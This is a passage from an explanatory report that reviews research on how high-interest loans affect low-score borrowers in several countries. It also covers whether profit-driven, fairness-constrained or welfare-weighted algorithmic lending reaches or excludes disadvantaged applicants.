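Applicants in the group selected for approval were 11 percentage points more likely to have a job, and their households were 5.8 points less likely to have gone hungry in the past month. Their incomes were higher by about 16% of the median. All the applicants were employed when they applied, so the loans probably helped people keep their jobs, for example by paying for transport when money was short.

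The loans also seem to have caused stress. The group scored worse on the study's combined measure of stress and depression, but the result was only borderline significant. J-PAL, a research network that promotes randomized trials, reports that symptoms of depression fell among men even though stress rose.

Karlan and Zinman also checked credit records for about two years to see whether the early gains gave way to a debt trap, in which people keep borrowing to repay earlier loans until they default. Applicants in the selected group were more likely to have a credit score, and their scores were no lower than other applicants' scores. The extra loans also appear to have been profitable, although less so than the lender's ordinary loans. This lender was therefore rejecting people even though, on average, both sides would have gained from a loan.

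### Payday borrowers in Britain and the United States

*How Do Payday Loans Affect Borrowers?*, by Gathergood, Guttman-Kenney and Hunt, found that payday loans harmed borrowers who only just qualified for them. It compared first-time applicants in the UK in 2012 and 2013 whose scores were just above or just below lenders' minimums. The data covered about 99% of the payday loans made, so they showed whether someone rejected by one lender had borrowed from another. The average loan was £260 for 17 days, which would have cost about £60 at the typical rate of about 500% a year.

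The loans seemed to help for the first two or three months, when borrowers had less of their other debt in default and were less likely to exceed their overdraft limits. But between six and twelve months after the loan, borrowers were 31 percentage points more likely to miss a payment on other credit and 13 points more likely to exceed an overdraft limit.

They had also taken on more personal loans and credit card debt. Having more accounts, and so more payments to miss, does not fully explain the result, because the amount in default on other credit also rose as a share of their total debt, by 7 percentage points.

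Credit files record missed payments, but not whether a loan kept someone from losing a job or being evicted. A borrower could fall behind on her credit card and still be glad she had used the loan to pay the rent. Payday loans may also do less harm now, because the UK capped their price in January 2015 and enforced its affordability rules more strictly.

The US evidence is mixed. Gathergood and colleagues review studies that link payday loans to missed bills and delayed medical care (Melzer, 2011) and to bankruptcy (Skiba and Tobacman, 2015). Others found that access to the loans helped people cope with natural disasters (Morse, 2011) and financial emergencies (Dobridge, 2016). Two studies disagree even though they both relied on the military's assignment of personnel to different bases. Carrell and Zinman (2014) found worse job performance where payday loans were available, while Carter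 and Skimmyhorn (2017) found no effect.

Researchers have also studied what happens after states ban these loans. Bhutta, Goldin and Homonoff (2016) report that some people turned to bank overdrafts, and Desai and Elliehausen (2017) report that others missed payments. This suggests that people still need money when an expensive loan is no longer available.

Some of these findings are compatible, because the same kind of loan can help one borrower after a flood and push another into bankruptcy. Many of the studies compare places or periods with different laws, so they measure how the availability of payday loans affects a whole population. Most people in that population never take one, so even a large effect on borrowers can be hard to detect. The research on 36% rate caps has the same limitation.

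### Phone loans in Africa

Automated phone loans are an almost pure case of algorithmic lending to people without good credit records, because software decides within moments whether to lend, using data such as the applicant's phone use or mobile payments. The loans are tiny, and studies have found modest benefits and little sign of harm.

In Nigeria, Björkegren and colleagues worked with a lender that approved a random group of applicants regardless of their credit scores. The first loans averaged $15 and lasted about four weeks, at annual rates of 195% to 287%. About three months later, applicants the lender would otherwise have rejected scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a measure of well-being, mainly because they were less depressed. The study ruled out large effects on income or spending, and offering larger loans made no clear difference.

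The gain in well-being is surprisingly large, at more than twice the average effect of cash-transfer programs on mental health. It may not last, because borrowers still owed 46% of the credit they had received when the interviewers called, and many had enjoyed the money but not yet repaid it. The results also come from only 1,618 of the 46,937 applicants the researchers invited to take part.

In *Fintech and Household Resilience to Shocks* (2019), Bharadwaj, Jack and Suri compared customers just above and below the minimum score for M-Shwari, a Kenyan phone loan that costs 7.5% for 30 days. Nearly two years after opening their accounts, people who had qualified were 6.3 percentage points less likely to have cut back on spending after a setback such as an illness or a lost job. About 68% of those who had not qualified had cut back. Qualifying for loans had no clear effect on savings or possessions.

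Brailovskaya and colleagues used the same method in Malawi. Among people who just missed qualifying for a Kutchova loan, 55% said they were satisfied with their finances, and the share was 12 percentage points higher among those who just qualified. That difference is surprisingly large, since the loans raised the average person's borrowing by only about $2. The study found no significant effect on a broader measure of financial security.

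The Malawi study also shows how a lender's interests can differ from its customers'. Kutchova made the most money from people who repaid late and incurred fees. A model trained to predict profit could therefore favor customers who are likely to repay late.

Larger loans to small businesses in poorer countries have also had limited effects. J-PAL's *Microcredit* (2018) reviews seven randomized trials and finds no increase in average household income and no widespread harm. But *Distributional Aspects of Microcredit Expansions* (Christiansen and Weeks, 2020) reanalyzes three of the trials and finds signs that business profits rose for some people and fell for others. This result depended on the machine-learning method used.

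### What default costs the borrower

Loans can help borrowers on average and seriously harm those who default. If 75 of 100 borrowers repay and gain $400 each, and 25 default and lose $800 each, the average gain is $100. A lender could accurately report that its loans help people, even though a quarter of its customers would have been better off without them.

Even a randomized trial cannot directly measure a loan's effect on people who default. In South Africa, 28.5% of the borderline borrowers did not repay in full. Measuring the loan's effect on them would require comparing them with the rejected applicants who would have defaulted if approved, and those applicants cannot be identified. Comparing defaulters with borrowers who repaid would not work either, since someone who defaulted because she lost her job would have had a bad year with or without the loan.

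The consequences of default also differ widely between countries. The Nigerian lender charged no late fees and simply refused to lend to defaulters again. The lender in Malawi threatened to report defaulters to credit bureaus but had not done so. The South African lender used collection agents and court summonses, and could have money deducted from borrowers' wages.

In the United States, a default can stay on a credit file for seven years and make later loans more expensive or impossible to get. The lender can also sue and, in most states, collect from the borrower's wages if it wins. If the applicant with a score of 590 stopped paying after a year, she would have paid about $2,550 and would still owe about $3,800. A borrower who defaults on a car loan can also lose the car and still owe thousands of dollars, as many of Credit Acceptance's customers did.

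Loan terms that increase defaults can still leave borrowers better off, so a lender that only tries to minimize defaults may reject terms that would help its customers. In an Indian trial that J-PAL describes, 9% of borrowers who had two months before their first payment defaulted, compared with 2% of the other borrowers. But the group given two months invested more in their businesses, and three years later their incomes were nearly 20% higher.

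### Why the findings differ

| Country | Typical loan | Annual rate | Followed for | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| South Africa | $127 over 4 months | 200% | 6–12 months; credit records for about 2 years | More jobs, less hunger, more stress |
| UK | £260 for 17 days | About 500% | Up to 12 months | Brief relief, then more missed payments |
| Nigeria | $15 for 28 days | 195–287% | About 3 months | Less depression |
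| Kenya | $5 for 30 days | About 90% | Nearly 2 years | Fewer cutbacks after setbacks |
| Malawi | $1.40 for 15 days | About 240%, plus late fees | 3–9 months | More satisfaction with finances |

The UK loans had the highest rate, but the rate alone does not explain the results, since South African borrowers gained from loans at 200%. The repayment schedule may matter more. A South African borrower with a $127 loan paid about $47 a month for four months, roughly 15% of a typical borrower's income. A UK borrower had to repay about £320 at once, and if she couldn't, she might borrow again. Gathergood and colleagues also mention research on a UK lender whose loans lasted six months. Applying for one of these loans lowered people's credit scores, but getting it did not lower them further.

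How long a study follows borrowers can also affect its findings. If the UK researchers had stopped after two or three months, they would have reported that payday loans helped. The Nigerian study stopped after about three months, so it cannot rule out a similar reversal. But the South African gains remained after six to 12 months, well after the loans were due, so early measurement cannot explain every favorable result.

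Many people in the UK already had credit cards, overdrafts and phone contracts, and a payday loan left them less money for those payments. Few people in the Kenyan study had borrowed from a bank, so they had fewer other debts to default on. They were also more likely to have to go without something when an unexpected bill arrived.

Finally, the studies measured different things. The UK study used only credit records, which show the harm a loan does but not most of its benefits. The African studies relied mainly on interviews about people's lives, and the one in South Africa found gains in jobs and food but none in credit scores. The UK results might have looked better if researchers had also asked about jobs and food, although a 31-point rise in missed payments would be hard to outweigh.

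### What carries over to US car and personal loans

None of these experiments tested the kind of loan that the applicant with a score of 590 is considering. The African phone loans are the least comparable. A $5 loan cannot do much damage, and its borrowers face mild penalties and have few alternatives, so the finding that such loans are mostly harmless does not show that a $5,000 loan is, let alone a $10,000 car loan.

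The South African trial is more relevant, because the loans were large relative to people's incomes and the lender pursued defaulters. It shows that a lender can reject applicants when both sides would have gained from the loan, and that a timely loan can help a borrower keep a job. Those effects could occur in the United States, where many people need a car to get to work. But a borrower who defaults and loses the car may also lose the job, so both the possible gain and the possible loss are larger.

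A UK payday loan is a poor model for a three-year loan with fixed monthly payments, even though the UK's credit bureaus, card debt and automated lenders are much like those in the United States. The closest US evidence is the study of Upstart's low-score borrowers. Its results are encouraging, but the evidence is strongest for people near two of the company's cutoffs.

A US lender could learn much more by approving some borderline applicants at random, as it might already do to test its model. It would need to follow both the approved and the rejected applicants for the full term of the loans and check employment, repossession and court records as well as credit scores.

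## Whether pursuing profit reaches or excludes disadvantaged borrowers

A lender that knew which applicants a loan would help might still reject some of them, because helping borrowers is not always profitable. Some lenders also aim to reach people who have trouble getting credit at all. A lender may therefore choose different applicants depending on whether it aims to make a profit, help borrowers or reach people with little access to credit.

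Suppose a lender has enough money for two $1,000 loans and gets four applications. The last column shows how much better or worse off the loan is expected to leave each applicant, after interest and allowing for the chance of default.

| Applicant | Lender's expected profit | Other offers | Expected benefit to the applicant |
|---|---|---|---|
| A has a steady salary and wants new furniture | $120 | Five | $50 |
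| B would put up her car as collateral | $90 | None | −$300 |
| C has no credit file | $20 | None | $150 |
| D needs to repair the van he works from | −$30 | One | $900 |

A lender that wants the most profit picks applicants A and B. One that wants to reach people without access to credit picks B and C, and one that wants to do the most good picks C and D. Nobody else will lend to B, but she will probably lose her car if she gets the loan.

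The same question comes up in other programs for poor people. The most deprived people may lack the skills or circumstances to make full use of help, so Haushofer et al. (2022) used a cash-transfer program in Kenya to study whether the most deprived gain the most from it.

### Evidence from three countries

The best evidence on how pursuing profit conflicts with reaching disadvantaged borrowers comes from lenders that approved borderline applicants at random. *Profits and Social Impacts* (Athey, Fava and colleagues, 2026) analyzes trials by three such lenders, in South Africa, the Philippines and Bosnia. According to Altiorem's summary of the paper, the South African lender made high-interest consumer loans, the Philippine one lent to entrepreneurs, and the Bosnian one was trying out loans to poorer people whom lenders usually considered too risky.

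The researchers used machine learning to predict the profit on a loan from what was known about the applicant before the loan. They then estimated how each lender's average profit margin would have changed if it had lent only to the third of applicants with the highest predicted profit. The margin would have risen by 7.4 percentage points in South Africa and 8.6 points in the Philippines. In Bosnia, the method could not reliably predict which applicants would be most profitable. The estimated gain averaged 4.8 points across the three trials.

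But the lenders would have made fewer of their loans to women, people with less education and people with lower incomes. Athey and colleagues also tested a rule that kept the mix of incomes roughly constant, by dividing applicants into five income bands and picking the most profitable third within each. This reduced the gain to 3.6 points in South Africa and 5.5 points in the Philippines, and the average gain by about half, to 2.5 points.

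A lender can raise its margin and still earn less in total. A lender that makes 300 loans of $100 at a 5% margin earns $1,500. If it makes only the best 100 of those loans and its margin rises to 12.4%, it earns $1,240. Making fewer loans increases its total profit only if it can find more customers like those 100 or has a better use for the money it no longer lends.

Random approval makes these estimates possible because the borrowers are then a fair sample of everyone in the trial. Researchers can estimate what would have happened if the lender had lent only to one type of borrower, such as the most profitable third. They can also estimate how approval affects incomes by comparing approved and rejected applicants of the same type.

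The income estimate is much less precise. In a trial of 600 people, researchers might look at the 200 most profitable, half of whom got loans. If monthly incomes typically vary by $400 from person to person, chance alone could produce a $110 difference between those who got loans and those who didn't. A loan that raised incomes by $50 a month would be very valuable to borrowers, but the trial would probably miss the effect.

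In the three-country study, the profit-maximizing policy increased borrowers' incomes by an estimated 18% in South Africa and 47% in the Philippines, according to Altiorem. But the true effects could plausibly be anywhere from −43% to 79% in South Africa and from −26% to 120% in the Philippines. The most profitable borrowers may also be the ones who gain most, but these estimates are too imprecise to show whether they do.

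The study shows that choosing borderline applicants for profit can exclude disadvantaged people, but not that better prediction reduces their access overall. A lender that sorts applicants more accurately may be able to lend to many people it used to reject. Disadvantaged borrowers could then get more loans than before, even if they get a smaller share of the total.

### When more loans lower a group's credit scores

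A lender could instead approve more people from a disadvantaged group than would maximize profit. *Delayed Impact of Fair Machine Learning* (Liu, Dean and colleagues, 2018) showed that this can leave the group worse off. At the time, most research on fairness in machine learning covered a single set of decisions and not what happened to people afterward.

In their model, a lender sees each applicant's credit score and can set a different cutoff for each group. A borrower who repays gains 75 points and one who defaults loses 150. A rejected applicant's score stays the same. If q is the probability that a borrower repays, her score changes on average by

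75q − 150(1 − q) = 225q − 150.

A loan to someone with more than a one-in-three risk of default will lower her credit score on average.

The model also assumes that a loan needs a higher chance of repayment to be profitable than to avoid lowering scores on average. If a default costs the lender four times as much as a repaid loan earns, the lender needs a repayment probability of at least 80% to break even. As it moves down to riskier applicants, a lender that maximizes profit will therefore stop well before its loans start to lower scores.

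Suppose that 20% of a group have a 90% chance of repaying, another 20% have a 75% chance, and another 40% have a 50% chance. The lender approves the safest people first:

| Share of the group approved | Average change in the whole group's score |
|---|---|
| 20% | +10.5 points |
| 40% | +14.3 points |
| 60% | +6.8 points |
| 80% | −0.8 points |

The profit-maximizing lender approves only the first 20%. The group would do better if the lender approved 40%, but worse if it approved 60%. If a rule requiring equal approval rates raised the approval rate to 80%, the group's average score would fall.

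Liu and colleagues tested the model on about 300,000 credit scores from 2003. When a default cost the lender four times what a repaid loan earned, equal approval rates lowered the average score of Black borrowers. They did not lower it when a default cost ten times what a repaid loan earned, because the lender was stricter with everyone. Equalizing approval rates only among people who would repay did not lower the average in either case, although Liu and colleagues prove that it can in other populations.

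The paper's alternative is to choose the cutoff that raises the group's average score the most, within a limit on lost profit. In the example, the lender would approve 40% of the group if that limit allowed it.

The gain of 75 points and loss of 150 are assumptions, and a credit score is a poor measure of welfare. The assumption that lenders are cautious also fails for lenders that recover a lot from defaulted loans. The lender described earlier that charges 30% and recovers 90% breaks even when 55% of borrowers default. The riskiest borrowers it would accept would lose about 49 points on average, so pursuing profit would lower their scores.

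*The Delayed Societal Cost of Unfairness* (Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo, 2026) extends the model to applicants who return to the same lender. An applicant just below the lender's break-even point is slightly unprofitable at first, but if she repays, her score rises and her next loan is less risky. A lender that lowers its cutoff for a disadvantaged group can therefore end up with smaller losses.

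In one simulation, a credit-score cutoff of about 655 for Black applicants maximized the lender's immediate profit. When applicants returned for more loans, lowering the cutoff to about 580 reduced the rejection rate without increasing the lender's losses. If repayment raised scores by only half as much, the cutoff could fall only to about 620. The benefit also depends on the lender keeping the customer, since a borrower with a better score may take her next loan from a competitor. In the United States, separate cutoffs by race would be disparate treatment.

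A lender can also gain by harming borrowers. If it judges its model by accuracy, rejecting someone who would have repaid counts as an error. When it makes risky loans and the borrowers default, their scores fall and rejecting them next time becomes correct. Valdrighi and colleagues simulated an extreme case in which defaults lowered scores but repayments did not raise them. The lender's accuracy improved as Black applicants became less likely to repay.

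Equal approval rates look more promising in a model that follows borrowers for longer. In the simulations in *Dynamic Modeling and Equilibria in Fair Decision Making* (2019), equal approval rates temporarily harmed the advantaged group but eventually left both groups better off. According to the paper, the best policy depends on the task and the starting conditions. These models can show that a fairness rule might backfire, but a lender would need data on its own borrowers to know whether it would.

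### Why borrowers can get stuck with expensive lenders

Profit-seeking lenders may also fail to reach borrowers who would be profitable. Bouyamourn and Tolbert (2026), in *Escaping the Subprime Trap in Algorithmic Lending*, model a market with a mainstream bank and a subprime bank that charges more. Loans to minority and majority borrowers are equally profitable on average, and both banks know this. But the banks have less information about minority applicants, more of whom have thin credit files, so they overestimate how much the returns on those loans will vary.

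This matters because banks often use a value-at-risk rule, which limits the chance of a very large loss. Suppose the mainstream bank expects to earn $50,000 a year from lending to the minority group, but will not accept more than a 5% chance of losing over $100,000. If returns follow a bell curve, their standard deviation can be at most about $91,000 to meet that limit. The true standard deviation is $80,000, which makes the chance of such a loss about 3%. But the bank believes it is $110,000, which would make the chance about 9%, so it refuses to lend.

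The bank learns only from its own loans, so it never discovers the mistake. The subprime bank earns more from each borrower who repays and can tolerate more uncertainty. If it expected to earn $90,000, it could accept a standard deviation of about $115,000. It lends to the minority group and, with no competition, charges the highest rate those borrowers will accept. Bouyamourn and Tolbert prove that this can continue indefinitely.

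Bouyamourn and Tolbert propose a temporary subsidy. In the example, about $31,000 a year would bring the mainstream bank within its limit at first. As the bank saw how the loans turned out, its estimate would fall, and eventually it would need no subsidy. The subprime bank would then have to cut its rate to compete. They note that the Federal Housing Administration's mortgage insurance already works as a partial guarantee of this kind.

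One of the two strong assumptions behind the trap is that a bank cannot learn from other lenders' loans. But credit bureaus exist partly to share that information, so a borrower who repays a subprime car loan can build a record that a mainstream bank will see. The trap is more plausible for payday loans and other debts that lenders often do not report.

The other assumption is that the bank accepts or rejects a whole racial group, which would be illegal in the United States. An extension of the model avoids this problem by letting the bank lend to minority applicants with complete files, so that only those with incomplete files are caught in the trap. A US bank could lawfully require complete files if it applied the requirement to everyone, although this might have a disparate impact.

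The paper's data on 431,551 mortgage applications from 2024 offer limited support. Lenders denied 26.1% of Black applicants with complete data and 57.6% of those whose income was missing, compared with 9.8% and 23.1% of white applicants. The increase was larger for Black applicants in percentage points, but both groups' denial rates were more than twice as high when income was missing. Only 2.3% of Black applicants had no income recorded, and the gap was already 16 points among applicants with complete data, so missing incomes cannot explain most of the gap. The comparison also does not adjust for credit scores.

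### Scoring applicants by how much a loan would help them

A lender could try to balance profit and welfare directly. *Credit Scores That Prioritize Customer Welfare* (2023) proposes predicting both for each applicant and approving anyone for whom

(1 − w) × expected profit + w × expected welfare gain

is at least zero. The weight w runs from zero, which ignores welfare, to one, which ignores profit.

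Suppose the lender in the first example now has enough money for all four applicants, and measures welfare in dollars:

| Weight on welfare | Approved | Lender's profit | Total benefit to borrowers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A, B, C | $230 | −$100 |
| 0.10 | A, B, C, D | $200 | $800 |
| 0.25 | A, C, D | $110 | $1,100 |

With a small weight, the lender also lends to D, who costs it little and gains a lot. If the weight is larger, the lender also turns down B, a profitable customer whom the loan would probably hurt.

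The paper tested the idea on data from the Nigerian trial of phone loans, measuring welfare by an index of depression and life satisfaction. Predicted profit rose with the credit score, but the clearest gains in welfare were among people with low scores, whom the lender would normally have rejected. The paper estimates that the lender could raise average welfare by 11% by giving up 0.1% of its profit, or by about 61% by giving up 1%.

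These percentages are hard to interpret because the average predicted effect on welfare was negative at the profit-maximizing end, and a percentage gain from a negative starting point has no clear meaning. The paper also leaves out the lender's fixed costs. Its more useful finding is that some low-score applicants seemed to gain a lot from loans that cost the lender little.

### Objections to welfare scores

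Someone has to choose how much weight to give well-being relative to profit. In the paper, a weight of 0.5 reduced profit by 27% compared with a weight of 0.1, and a lender answerable to shareholders is unlikely to accept that reduction voluntarily. A regulator could set the weight or, as the paper suggests, ask lenders to disclose their welfare predictions. No weight is neutral, because profit is measured in money and well-being on an index. Even "equal" weights depend on how much money someone thinks a point on the index is worth.

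Welfare is also much harder to predict than repayment. A lender learns whether a borrower repaid, but never how she would have done without the loan. To train a model that predicts welfare, it would need a randomized trial, and probably new trials as conditions changed. The Nigerian model predicted welfare from the credit score alone, so it gave the same prediction to everyone with the same score, whatever they needed the money for. It also used results from only about three months after people applied.

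Larger loans and longer trials may make borrowers' gains easier to predict. The Innovation Growth Lab describes a trial in Egypt that offered business owners loans either two or four times the size of their previous ones. After two and a half years, average profits were 10% higher among owners offered the larger loans, a difference that could have been due to chance. But the quarter of owners with the largest predicted gains saw a large increase. Altiorem's summary of the three-country study concludes that lenders will probably improve faster at predicting profit than at predicting benefits to borrowers.

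Welfare scores can also be criticized as paternalistic, because a lender using them might refuse a loan to someone who wants it and would repay. In the Nigerian trial, Björkegren and colleagues found that 94% of those surveyed did not regret borrowing from the lender, which suggests that few of them would have wanted to be refused. But *Microcredit in Theory and Practice* mentions the argument that psychological biases lead some people to borrow more than is good for them.

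This objection applies to turning B away but not to approving D. A lender could use welfare scores only to approve additional applicants, and could tell applicants like B about the risk and let them decide. In the example, it would then approve all four applicants and earn $200.

Approving extra applicants is also legally safer in the United States. A lender that rejected B for her own good would have to tell her that was the reason. If such rejections fell mainly on a protected group, the lender would struggle to defend them where disparate-impact law applies, because they would be unrelated to creditworthiness.
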